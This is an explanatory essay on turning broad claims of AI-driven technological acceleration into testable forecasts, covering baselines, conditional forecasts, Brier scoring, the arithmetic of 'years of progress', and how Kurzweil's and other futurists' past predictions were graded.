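# Turning claims of sweeping technological progress into forecasts that can be judged

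## What the claims say and what a testable forecast needs

People have long predicted that technology will bring as much progress in a few years as in the past hundred, or that it will change daily life beyond recognition. These predictions are hard to check because the people who make them rarely state what to measure, what to compare it with, or by when. Forecasters address this by operationalizing the prediction, which means replacing the vague statement with an observable outcome and a rule for judging it. Weather services and intelligence agencies developed much of this method in the twentieth century, and public forecasting sites such as Metaculus now apply it to questions about artificial intelligence.

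Most of the recent claims are about AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), of the research group Forethought, argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to stand in for human researchers would drive "a century of technological progress in a decade", and called this "more likely than not". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post that Fortune (2026) dates to June 2025, that the 2030s would probably be "wildly different from any time that has come before". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said on American television in April 2023 that AI was "more profound than fire or electricity". He had used nearly the same words at a company meeting in 2018 (Prakash, 2023, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’*) and at Davos in January 2020 (BNN Bloomberg, 2020, *Google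 CEO thinks AI will be more a profound change than fire*).

The newest of these claims dates from 30 September 2026, when Dan Schulman, chief executive of the American telecoms company Verizon, told a conference in Detroit to expect "the collapse of the 21st century" within five to ten years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This revolution is happening in years, not decades’*, reports that the interviewer asked what he meant by "collapse", and he answered that a hundred years of progress would happen in that time. Her question helped clarify the claim, but she could have asked more.

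### The five missing parts

Schulman's claim is worded as a measurement, but anyone who tried to take that measurement would get stuck almost immediately. "Years of progress" are an amount of advance, stated as the time it would take at some named baseline rate. Dividing them by the calendar years they took gives an acceleration factor, which is 10 if Schulman's century of progress takes ten years and 20 if it takes five.

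Schulman didn't say which outcome he meant by progress, and cancer survival, output per worker and the number of proven theorems can all move at different speeds. His baseline is a bigger problem because the progress "we would have made" means progress from 2026 to 2126 in a world without the new technology, which nobody will ever observe. He did give a range of dates, but even if little has happened by 2031, the claim can't be judged false until the autumn of 2036. He didn't say which person, agency or set of data should be used to judge it. He also gave no probability, only an "I think" in front of the first version.

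MacAskill and Moorhouse did far more of this work, mostly in footnotes, and their paper shows that it is hard even for careful people. They define technological progress "in a very broad sense", and their list of what the last century produced runs from penicillin and the transistor to Gödel's theorems, second-wave feminism and population ethics. When they calculate, however, they switch to total factor productivity, the part of growth in economic output that more labour and more capital do not explain. Economists often read it as a measure of technology. Here it is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for progress in the broad sense, and a new theory of justice will not show up in it. They also argue that the decade could deliver a century of progress even if medicine stood still, provided that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology moved fast enough. A reader who cares mainly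 about disease would not call that a century of progress.

Their baseline is also inconsistent. One footnote sets it at productivity growth of 1.25% a year, but the next uses 1.5% when considering a pessimistic model in which many experiments have to run one after another. In that model productivity would grow by 19.6% a year, which they compare with a bar of 15%, ten times the baseline. The margin is thin, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear", especially once they add back the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. Using the earlier baseline, which is only a quarter of a percentage point lower, would have reduced the bar by a sixth, to 12.5%.

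Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses the Industrial Revolution as his yardstick. Business Today (2026) quotes him in February 2026 on an effect ten times as large "but happening at 10 times the speed". Together, these imply a pace a hundred times that of the Industrial Revolution. Whether this is faster or slower than Schulman's century in a decade depends on one's estimate of the Industrial Revolution's pace, for which Hassabis did not give a figure.

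Pichai's comparison has none of the five parts. Because it has no date by which it must come true, he could repeat it for five years without being proved wrong.

Altman hedged his claim. Just before the sentence about wildly different 2030s, he wrote that "in the most important ways" they may not be wildly different, since people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that people in 1000 BCE did all of those things, so the sentence amounts to a forecast that people will be alive. Altman's two statements do not contradict each other, because they concern different sides of life. But he did not specify in advance which sides each one covers, so one or the other will seem to fit whatever 2039 looks like. His claim that 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel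 insights" is easier to test because it gives a year and a hint of a probability, though someone still has to decide what counts as a novel insight.

### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts check wording with the clairvoyance test, which catches most of these faults. They imagine a clairvoyant who knows every future fact, including every price, death, patent and conversation, but not what the questioner had in mind. A question passes if she can answer it without asking what the words mean.

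Even someone who had all the facts about the future could not say whether AI will have changed the world beyond recognition by 2035. They would first need to know who is supposed to fail to recognize it (a farmer in Kenya, a programmer in Seattle, someone who fell asleep in 2025) and whether that person is looking at a street, a hospital or their own working day.

A forecaster can answer yes or no to this question: averaged over the twelve months of 2035, will the US Bureau of Labor Statistics report that fewer than 60% of Americans aged 25 to 54 have a job? The figure was about 80% in the mid-2020s and fell to roughly 70% in April 2020, at the worst point of the pandemic, so a fall below 60% would be unlike anything in living memory. The questioner also needs to write down the resolution criteria, which specify what observations would make the forecast right or wrong, by what date and on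 whose data. The criteria should also cover problems with the data, for example by stating that the first published figures count if the bureau later revises them, and that the question is void if the bureau drops the series.

The new question covers only work, and the world could become very strange while four in five adults of that age still went to a job. Someone who believes the original claim can fairly object that the new question misses the point. Passing the clairvoyance test ensures that a question can be answered, but not that the answer is relevant to what people wanted to know.

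Schulman's baseline also fails the test. A clairvoyant knows only what will happen, so she could not say what would have happened in a century without AI. A usable baseline must be either a rate already measured over a named past period or a projection written down beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a suitable one, the average pace of the past century carried forward.

### Forecasts with a condition attached

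In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse start their decade soon after AI reaches parity with human researchers, not in 2025. Parity is the point at which AI systems can together do almost all the mental work that research requires. The effects may then take a few years to start. This makes their claim a conditional forecast, one that applies only if a stated event happens first. The claim also requires that developers keep scaling AI up and that there is no collective agreement to slow down.

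Nobody can fail a conditional forecast until its condition comes true. If parity never arrives, "a century in a decade after parity" is neither right nor wrong; it is void, like a bet on a horse race that the organisers call off. So the claim needs a partner, a separate forecast of the condition. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that parity arrives by 2045, and a 55% chance that a century in a decade follows if it does. The chance of getting both is 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33. This person can honestly say that the acceleration is "more likely than not", meaning given parity, while thinking that the odds are two to one against parity by 2045 followed by such a decade. (The figures are for illustration.)

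MacAskill and Moorhouse express both timing and likelihood in words. They think parity is likely within two decades. For the harder milestone of AI matching the best human researchers, the paper calls it fairly likely "within the coming years", while the web text of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives "within the coming decade or two". In Forethought's shorter newsletter version, also titled *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the acceleration "may well begin before the decade is out". These statements are barely compatible, and a reader could infer dates fifteen years apart from them.

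The condition must pass the clairvoyance test too. Otherwise, if the decade after parity disappoints, one can always decide that it wasn't really parity. In the web text, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing beforehand on a "trigger point" for the start of the explosion, such as when AIs have automated 50% of the labour of machine learning researchers. This is much better than "parity", but a clairvoyant would still need to know whether the 50% refers to hours or tasks, and whether those tasks are the ones researchers did in 2025 or the ones they do by then, having moved on to whatever the machines can't handle.

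Other conditionals can't turn out wrong because the conclusion only restates the condition. Altman wrote that if researchers can do ten years of research in a year, or in a month, "then the rate of progress will obviously be quite different". The condition already describes research moving 10 or 120 times as fast.

### Why a number, and how to grade it

"Likely", "may well" and "more likely than not" express rough probabilities, but a testable forecast should replace them with numbers because people read them differently. In 1951 American analysts warned of a "serious possibility" of a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia. A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates in the 1950s and 1960s, what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean something much lower.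 Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Hassabis told a podcast that there was a "very good chance" of artificial general intelligence within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. In remarks that Business Today reported, he said "maybe within the next five years". He may have had the same probability in mind both times, but his listeners have no way of knowing.

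A number also makes it possible to keep score. The usual method goes back to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who published it in 1950. Take the stated probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the gap, and average over all *N* forecasts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

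Suppose two people both call an event "likely", but one means 60% and the other 95%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.0025, where lower is better. If it doesn't, their scores are 0.36 and 0.90. Without the percentages, the two forecasts would be identical, and after a miss both people could say that "likely" doesn't mean certain.

In the second example, eight of ten questions turn out yes. A forecaster who said 80% each time scores (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. One who said 100% each time was "right" just as often but scores a worse 0.20. If someone believes the chance is *q* but states *p*, their expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best to state the chance they believe, without overstating or understating their confidence.

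Grading a forecaster takes many questions, and a sweeping claim taken whole supplies only one. Someone who gives a 55% chance to a century of progress in a decade will get a Brier score of 0.20 if it happens and 0.30 if it does not. Both are close to the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get, so we can learn very little about a forecaster's judgement from one event at modest odds.

### False, untestable, or testable only late

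Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. By 1985 they plainly were not, but Simon deserves credit for making a claim specific enough to be proved false.

Pichai's comparison with fire may be true, but as worded, no observation would count against it, and calling it false would be as unfounded as calling it confirmed. A near deadline does not help if the outcome is vague. Schulman also expects "some form of AGI" within six to eighteen months, by March 2028 at the latest, but almost any new product could fit that description. An outsider can tighten such wording, but the result is a new claim that the original forecaster is free to disown. It is better to ask the forecaster before the deadline whether he accepts the new terms.

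The forecast by MacAskill and Moorhouse is testable, but probably not soon. If parity took the full two decades, followed by a lag of a few years and then the ten years themselves, the forecast could be judged in the late 2050s. Some evidence could arrive sooner. In their simplest model, research effort has to grow about 600-fold over the decade, roughly doubling every year. They round this up to 1,000-fold, then raise it to 10,000-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year, to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. People could check that growth within two or three years of parity. This would test only half of the argument, because the main dispute is over whether more thinking produces more technology when laboratories and clinical trials cannot speed up to match. But if research effort had grown that fast for six or seven years and productivity had hardly risen, the forecast would look very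 unlikely to come true well before its deadline.

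## How to calculate "25 years of progress"

Calculating "25 years of progress" requires a quantity to measure, *P*, and a baseline rate of gain. *P* could be output per head, life expectancy or the number of calculations a dollar buys. The number of years of progress in a period is the gain in *P* over that period divided by the gain in one year at the baseline rate.

The word "gain" can mean two things, though. In the absolute version it means the plain increase, so going from 50 to 60 counts for as much as going from 100 to 110. The proportional version goes by percentages, and there 50 to 60 matches 100 to 120. Logarithms handle the proportional version, because equal percentage rises are equal steps in log *P*:

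$$Y_{\text{abs}} = \frac{P_1 - P_0}{b} \qquad\qquad Y_{\text{prop}} = \frac{\ln P_1 - \ln P_0}{\ln(1+g)}$$

Here *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the values at the start and the end, *b* is the baseline gain per year in *P*'s units, and *g* is the baseline growth rate (0.02 for 2%).

### Steady growth can pass for acceleration

Suppose output per head has grown by 2% a year for a century and keeps doing so. If today's level is 100, it was about 14 a century ago, so it has risen by 86. At the same growth rate, adding another 86 would take a little over 31 years. Output per head rose by 39 in the past 25 years, and adding another 39 would take just under 17 years.

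So in 2057 someone could claim that the world had made a century of progress in 31 years, an acceleration factor of about 3. The claim would be true in absolute terms, even though the growth rate had not changed. In proportional terms, a century of progress would take 100 years and 25 years of progress would take 25, so the factor would be 1.

When something grows at a steady percentage, each doubling adds as much as all earlier growth combined. At 2% a year, a doubling takes 35 years.

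The absolute version also gives different results depending on the measure used. If the cost of computing halves every year, calculations per dollar double, and each year's absolute gain is twice the last. Measured in dollars per calculation, the same history shows gains that halve every year. The proportional version gives the same result for both measures. But it is a poor guide when each added unit matters equally, as with lives saved.

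The choice also changes what would have to happen for the popular claims to come true. The table assumes a 2% baseline, and its last column shows what would be needed only to repeat what the past 25 or 100 years actually added.

| Claim | Proportional | Absolute, at today's yearly gain | Absolute, repeating the past period's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years of progress in 5 | 64% rise, 10.4% a year | 50% rise, 8.4% a year | 39% rise, 6.8% a year |
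| A century of progress in 10 | 7.2-fold rise, 21.9% a year | 3-fold rise, 11.6% a year | 86% rise, 6.4% a year |

In the last column, a century of progress in a decade requires slightly slower growth than 25 years of progress in five years, although it sounds twice as fast. This is because most of the past century's gains came near its end.

A shortcut for the proportional column is to raise 1 + *g* to the power of the acceleration factor. Five times the pace at 2% is 1.02⁵, or 1.104. With yearly compounding, multiplying the percentage instead gives a slightly low result. For ten times the pace at 1.5%, it gives 15%, while the exact figure is 16.1%.

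### When progress runs in a straight line

Life expectancy has risen closer to linearly than exponentially. In the United States, it rose from about 47 years in 1900 to about 77 in 2000, an average gain of 0.3 years per calendar year. By 2024 it had reached 79. At the twentieth-century rate, that two-year gain equals about seven years of progress, though it took 24 years.

Getting 25 years of progress in the next five would mean raising American life expectancy by 7.5 years, to 86.5. The proportional version would require about 89. The choice of baseline period makes a bigger difference. At the pace of 2000 to 2024, about a month a year, 25 years of progress would raise life expectancy only to 81. The choice of population matters too, since the world average rose from about 66 to 73 over the same period, or roughly a hundred days a year.

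A straight line also counts as slowing down in one version but not the other. A steady gain of 0.3 years per year is a growth rate of 0.6% at age 47 but only 0.4% at age 79.

Economists have the same disagreement over total factor productivity (TFP). Textbook models assume that it grows by a constant percentage. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested that against a model in which it rises by a roughly constant amount each year. If American TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year, which was 2.5% growth at first and is about 1% once the level reaches 2.5. On this view, the productivity slowdown is a fall in the percentage growth rate while the yearly gain stays roughly constant.

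Their evidence is fairly strong. They initially gave the percentage model a 90% chance of being right, but the data to 2022 shifted almost all the probability to the additive model. Across 23 countries, the percentage model's ten-year forecasts had errors 30% to 60% larger than the additive model's. Ireland was an exception, and China's record, which has a sharp break around 1980, was inconclusive. They acknowledge that they could not rule out a gentler upward curve.

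The size of the yearly step can change. Philippon's earlier paper, *Additive Growth*, dates such changes to the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. In the NBER version of the newer paper, Jones and colleagues therefore call American growth "conditionally additive". On a scale where 1890 is 1, they estimate that the yearly step rose from about 0.02 before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950, an absolute acceleration by a factor of 3.5. In the percentage model, growth rose over the same period from about 1.5% to 2%, a factor of 1.3. Today's claims of a 5- or 10-fold acceleration exceed both factors, but they exceed the percentage model's by much more.

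### Kurzweil's 20,000 years

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made one of the largest claims of this kind in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He predicted that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress "at today's rate". His baseline was the pace of progress in 2000, and he used the absolute version.

He reached his figures by assuming that the rate of progress doubles every decade. They roughly match the sum of ten years at twice the starting pace, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times.

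$$10 \times (2 + 4 + 8 + \dots + 1024) = 20{,}460$$

Stopping a decade earlier gives 10,220 years of progress, which fits the figure of 10,000 years in 90 in the Long Now Foundation's *Ray Kurzweil*, a summary of one of his talks. The sum also matches his claim of a century of progress in 25 calendar years, with 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and 40 in the first half of the third.

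This method applies the pace reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the pace rises smoothly instead, the total is (10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,800 years, and the first 100 years' worth of progress takes 30 years. This correction is minor relative to the size of the claim.

More than half of the total also falls in the 2090s, according to a smooth curve that Fehlinger (2000) fitted to the 20,000 figure in a mailing-list post, *Re: Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. The curve gives 71 years of progress by 2025, 504 by 2050 and 19,420 by 2100.

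The Long Now summary also shows how easily a baseline can change. It equates the next century's progress with that of "the last 20,000 years", which is a different claim from 20,000 years of progress at today's rate. If the rate of progress had always doubled every decade, the last 20,000 years would add up to only about 14 years of progress at the 2000 rate, and one more decade would match that total.

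Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected to this consequence. Kurzweil had repeated the number at a conference in autumn 2002, and bloggers passed it on, including Shelton (2002) in *Ray Kurzweil*. Felten replied in *How Much Progress?*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). The figure had sounded roughly plausible to him at first, but he calculated that it implies the rate of progress grows by about 7% a year and so doubles every ten years. That would mean humanity made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as in the million years before, which Felten wrote "just can't be right."

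Felten's arithmetic is correct, though with yearly compounding the rate is nearer 7.5%, which slightly weakens Kurzweil's case. But Felten assumed that the doubling time had always been ten years, and Kurzweil's essay had already said that the rate of acceleration is itself growing, so doublings used to take longer. If the pace doubled only every 50 years before 1992, the last ten years account for a sixth of all progress instead of half.

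That reply helps Kurzweil, but not enough. He estimates that the whole twentieth century was worth 25 years of progress at the 2000 rate, or 20 in an essay he reissued for a book's anniversary (Kurzweil, 2020, *celebrating*). If the pace doubled during the 1990s, that decade was worth about 7 of the 25 years. More than a quarter of the century's progress would then have come in its last ten years, even though earlier decades produced antibiotics and air travel. The reply also undercuts his headline figure of 20,000 years, because if acceleration keeps accelerating, there's no reason for the doubling time to stay at ten years until 2100, and the total is wrong.

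Kurzweil could answer that Felten measured the wrong thing. Felten took progress to mean something like knowledge or well-being, while Kurzweil counted "paradigm shifts", fundamental changes of method such as the move from vacuum tubes to transistors. Kurzweil claimed that the time such a shift takes halves every decade.

His own examples don't fit a ten-year halving for long. He says a paradigm shift took "a century or two" in the year 1000 and a few years by 2001. Going from 150 years to 4 takes about five halvings, or one every two centuries on average. If the time had halved every decade since 1900, a shift that took 4 years in 2000 would have taken about 4,000 in 1900. The ten-year halving therefore describes at most the half-century before he wrote. If it continued, paradigm shifts would take about eight months by 2026. Nobody can check that without a rule for what counts as a shift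 and when one is complete.

His best data are on computers, and they don't show the pace of progress doubling every ten years either. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. The proportional growth rate therefore tripled over most of a century, whereas the absolute annual gain grows 1,024-fold in a decade when speed per dollar doubles every year.

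Fehlinger also tried a test that looks forward from a past date. On Kurzweil's curve, the 40 years from 1960 to 2000 brought 237 years of progress at the 1960 rate. In 1956 the novelist Robert Heinlein imagined household robots by 1970. By 2000 the curve gives more than 300 years of progress at the 1956 rate, but those robots still didn't exist. This suggests that someone who hears "300 years of progress" will picture far more than the number represents, though it doesn't refute the curve, since robots may just be hard to build.

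In *The Singularity*, a talk from about 2001, Kurzweil expected the next 25 years to bring four times the progress of the twentieth century. Those 25 years have now passed. If output per head had grown at a steady 2% a year across both periods, its gain over the 25 years would have been three-quarters of the previous century's gain in absolute terms and one quarter in proportional terms.

### Which baseline

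A forecaster can take the baseline rate of progress from the recent past, a long-run average, or the growth that would have happened without the new technology. With recent American TFP growth of about 1% a year as the baseline, "25 years of progress in 5 years" means growth of 5.1% a year, compared with 13.1% if the baseline is the early post-war rate of 2.5%.

A recent baseline is closest to what people have experienced, but a few odd years can distort it, and it may already include some of the speed-up the forecaster wants to detect. The baseline needs fixed dates, because one that always means "the last ten years" will rise along with the progress it is supposed to measure.

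Long averages, such as the past century's pace that MacAskill and Moorhouse project forward, smooth out unusual years. For TFP, however, continuing at the same pace could mean growing by the same percentage each year or by the same amount. At 1.5% growth a year, fitting the next century of progress into a decade requires 16.1% a year. On the additive line that Jones and colleagues draw, TFP stands near 3 in 2026 (with 1947 as 1) and would gain another 2.5 over the next hundred years. Achieving that gain in a decade requires 6.3% a year. If the additive model is right, the acceleration that MacAskill and Moorhouse predict is much easier to reach, but it also produces much less progress.

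The problem with Schulman's baseline was that nobody can observe the future without the technology, but economists can model it. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) does this for earlier automation. (This is Charles Jones, not the Callum Jones of the additive-growth paper.) It estimates how much TFP would have grown if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines and workers kept improving at their historical rates. In the preliminary results, growth from 1950 to 2023 would have been 87% lower.

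Measured against that frozen world, the 73 years after 1950 delivered about 560 years of progress, because actual TFP growth was 1 / 0.13, or nearly eight times, the frozen rate. Yet growth did not speed up eightfold during those years. In the same way, a claim that AI will bring "a century of progress in a decade" compared with a world without AI could prove correct even if growth statistics look entirely ordinary.

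The 87% also depends on Jones and Tonetti's model, which assumes that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

A more modest option is to use a forecast published before the technology arrived as the baseline. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected ten-year productivity forecasts since 1992. But any error in the forecast carries over into the count of years of progress. If forecasters were too optimistic, actual progress will look slow even if nothing went wrong. According to Jones and colleagues, the survey's forecasts were further from actual TFP than their own additive model was, particularly between 2010 and 2020.

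### Adding up unlike fields

So far *P* has been one quantity, but "progress" covers many. Adding years of life to calculations per dollar requires deciding how much each should count.

Suppose one field normally improves by 5% a year but improves by 50% a year for a decade, while a slower field stays at 1% a year throughout (all in log terms). At their normal rates, the fast field has made 100 years of progress and the slow one 10. The average is 55 years if the fields are weighted equally, but 13 if the fast field gets a weight of only 3%. Combining the growth rates first and then converting to years gives 85 years with equal weights and 22 with the 3% weight. The same decade can therefore count as anywhere from 13 to 85 years of progress, depending on the weights and the order of the calculation. Developers of AI capability indices, which pool many tests into one score, have to make similar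 choices.

Economic statistics take their weights from prices, so when prices change a lot, measured growth can depend heavily on which prices are used. Suppose computers make up $3 of a $100 economy. Computer output then rises 100-fold, the price of each unit falls to a hundredth, and nothing else changes. At the old prices, the economy has grown from $100 to $397. At the new prices, it has grown by 3%. If normal growth is 2% a year, the first figure amounts to 70 years of progress and the second to a year and a half.

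The US Bureau of Economic Analysis described this bias in its own figures, noting that fixed weights overstate growth after the year they come from and understate it before it. Its remedy was a chain-type measure, which keeps updating the weights. In the example, if computers stay at 3% of spending, updating the weights every year gives growth of about 15%, or seven years of progress.

A field with a small weight can still have a large effect on the average. Between 1959 and 1973, according to the National Academies, computer inputs contributed less than a tenth of one percent to American growth. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that in the 1980s computer makers accounted for under 3% of private output but a third of the whole economy's TFP growth. An average that depends so heavily on one small industry is a poor guide to how most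 fields are doing.

Weighted averages also assume that a great deal of one thing can make up for a lack of another. Jones and Tonetti think that production mostly doesn't work like that. They treat tasks as "weak links", so that output can never exceed what the scarcest task allows. With two equally important tasks *A* and *B*, a simple version of their formula is

$$\frac{1}{Y} = \frac{1}{A} + \frac{1}{B}$$

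If both start at 1, total output *Y* is 0.5. Making *A* a hundred times larger raises *Y* only to 0.99. Even an infinite *A* would only double *Y* from its starting value, which is 35 years of progress at a 2% baseline. With an equal-weighted average of the two growth rates, the same hundredfold gain in *A* would raise *Y* tenfold, or 116 years of progress at the same baseline.

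## What happened when old predictions and bets were graded

Kurzweil's forecast of 20,000 years of progress cannot be tested until 2100, but his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* also contained long lists of smaller predictions for 2009 and 2019. Kurzweil graded the 2009 list himself, and volunteers graded both. His score for the 2009 list was about twice the volunteers' score, at least partly because they read ordinary words such as "common" differently.

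### Kurzweil's marks and everyone else's

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil replied that singling out seven was unfair because he had made 108, and that 102 of them were already right or would be within a few years. That October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) went through his predictions one by one. He now counted 147, and graded 115 as entirely correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning he expected them to come true in the next year or two.

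Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, reports in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) that he split Ray Kurzweil's predictions into 172 statements and asked outside volunteers to mark each one true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Eighteen people signed up, and nine of them made a total of 531 assessments. A second group, on a volunteering site called Youtopia, made another 204. In 2020 he repeated the exercise for the 2019 list with 34 graders, who made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the totals for that round.

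| List | Graded by | Statements | Right or mostly right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| 2009 | Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

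The volunteers' figures are shares of assessments, and the last row adds up to 101% because of rounding. Forbes writer Alex Knapp also went through the 2009 list and found most of it wrong, according to The New Atlantis.

Even counting the predictions is difficult. Kurzweil's own count rose by 39 in nine months, and Armstrong's was higher still, because a paragraph about the future doesn't divide naturally into separate predictions. For example, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true. Armstrong's method scores this as one out of two, while anyone who counts it as a single prediction will probably call it a miss.

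Armstrong's grading instructions, which he published in a companion post also titled *Assessing Kurzweil*, raised the score in some ways and lowered it in others. He allowed Kurzweil two extra years, to 2011, and told graders not to mark down trivial predictions, so "computers will get faster" would count as true. But he also told them to give ambiguous statements no benefit of the doubt, and to ask whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it.

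Different instructions would have produced a different figure from 42%, but it's hard to see how they could have produced 86%. The two-year allowance already covered much of what Kurzweil calls "essentially correct", and even without that category he gave himself 78%. He could still argue that the volunteers hadn't heard of the latest gadgets. One reader suggested testing this by showing graders Kurzweil's evidence and asking them to mark again. That would separate disputes about facts from disputes about words, which Armstrong's published scores don't do.

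The lower score for 2019 may mean that twenty-year predictions are harder than ten-year ones, although different people did the grading. Some of Kurzweil's defenders think he is right about what will happen but too early about when. Regrading the 2019 list in 2029 and 2039 would test this, but graders should consider why a prediction came true. Kurzweil had predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely by 2019. Both predictions were false that year and arguably true in 2020 because of the pandemic, so a grader who started a few months later could have marked them correct.

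### The words that split the graders

Armstrong also measured how closely the graders of the 2019 list agreed. He put their answers on a scale from 1 ("true") to 5 ("false") and took the standard deviation of the answers to each statement. The standard deviation is 0 if everyone agrees, about 1.4 if the answers are spread evenly across the scale, and 2 if half the graders say true and half say false. The average was 0.97, which is middling agreement.

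The graders all agreed on only five statements, which they marked false. Most were about virtual reality, including predictions that phone calls would routinely carry three-dimensional images and that an artificial sense of touch would be "fully convincing". These predictions were vivid enough for people to see that they had failed.

Graders disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, about the prediction that "computation in general is everywhere", so that lacking a computer "is rarely an issue" for a student. The same figure would result if 36% of graders said true, 36% said false and the rest couldn't decide. Averaging the grades would put such a statement in the middle of the scale, where few graders had put it.

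Both camps had a reasonable case. "Everywhere" is true if it means that nearly every American student in 2019 was within reach of a phone or a school laptop, but false if it means that computers had been built into the walls and furniture, as described in another prediction on the list. "Rarely an issue" is vague about how rarely and for whom. Lacking a computer is no great problem at a school that lends out laptops, but it is for a teenager typing an essay on a phone. If Kurzweil had written that fewer than 5% of American schoolchildren would live in a home without a computer, the graders could have looked it up.

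The next widest split, at 1.6, was over whether electronic devices had "fully replaced" rotating memories such as hard disks. Many laptops no longer had hard disks in 2019, but data centres still did. Armstrong thought the prediction was simply false, and suspected that the word "fully" had caused the disagreement.

The share of "cannot decide" answers is a poor measure of vagueness. The statement that drew the most such answers said scientists now fully recognize that the brain has many specialized regions, each with its own wiring. Readers pointed out that this was common knowledge long before 1999, so it was barely a prediction. The vague statement about students, however, drew many confident answers that contradicted each other. The 10% to 13% share of undecided answers therefore probably understates how much the wording mattered.

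### Rennie's charge

In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), John Rennie, a former editor in chief of Scientific American, argued that Kurzweil benefited from loose wording and that most of his predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". His main example was a talk in February 2005, in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010, shrinking into clothes and surroundings, and that devices would write images directly onto the retina. Taken literally, the prediction failed. If it only meant that phones and tablets would take over much of what computers did, it had already come true when he made it, because BlackBerrys and Treos had been on sale since 2002.

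Kurzweil replied to Anissimov and similar critics that he welcomed accountability, but that reviewers must avoid selection bias and "myopic interpretations" of his words. He has a point about selection, since we can learn little from seven misses without seeing the other hundred predictions. He is also right that "common" doesn't mean universal, and that a forecast that comes true three years late is much better than one that never does.

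But he reads some words broadly and others narrowly, depending on what the prediction needs. To show that most portable computers have no keyboard, he counts cameras and music players as portable computers. To find "at least a dozen computers" on and around a typical person, he includes those on the desk as well as in the pockets, and suggests counting each core of a chip separately. He reads his prediction about glasses that project images into the eye more strictly, noting that he never said such displays would be common.

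His defence of his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009 is weaker still. In January 2010 he said that "many if not most" semiconductors were already of this kind. By October he claimed this only for image sensors and chips with tiny mechanical parts. A few lines later he cited a forecast that chips using the leading stacking method would make up 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015. Few people would say a technology was in common use in 2009 if analysts expected it to have 6% of the market by 2015.

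### Kahn, Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Outsiders have graded other futurists' predictions too, though rarely as extensively as Kurzweil's. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that fewer than half had arrived on time. Predictions about computing and communications did much better, at about 80%, which he attributed to long, steady falls in the cost of the underlying components that gave forecasters a trend to extend.

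Arb Research, a consultancy, graded predictions that the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein made in their nonfiction. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky (2022) explains that he commissioned the work and chose these three because they were famous for their stories, not for having been right. In about eight weeks, Arb gathered 475 files, covering roughly a third of what they wrote, searched them for predictions and paid contractors to score the hundreds it found. It also offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell they could show to be wrong.

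Arb added a five-point difficulty scale, which Armstrong's exercise lacked. The scale runs from things that were already generally known, through expert consensus and speculation in line with a trend, to predictions with no trend behind them. For predictions made at least 30 years ahead, Karnofsky puts Asimov and Clarke at about half right and Heinlein at about 35%.

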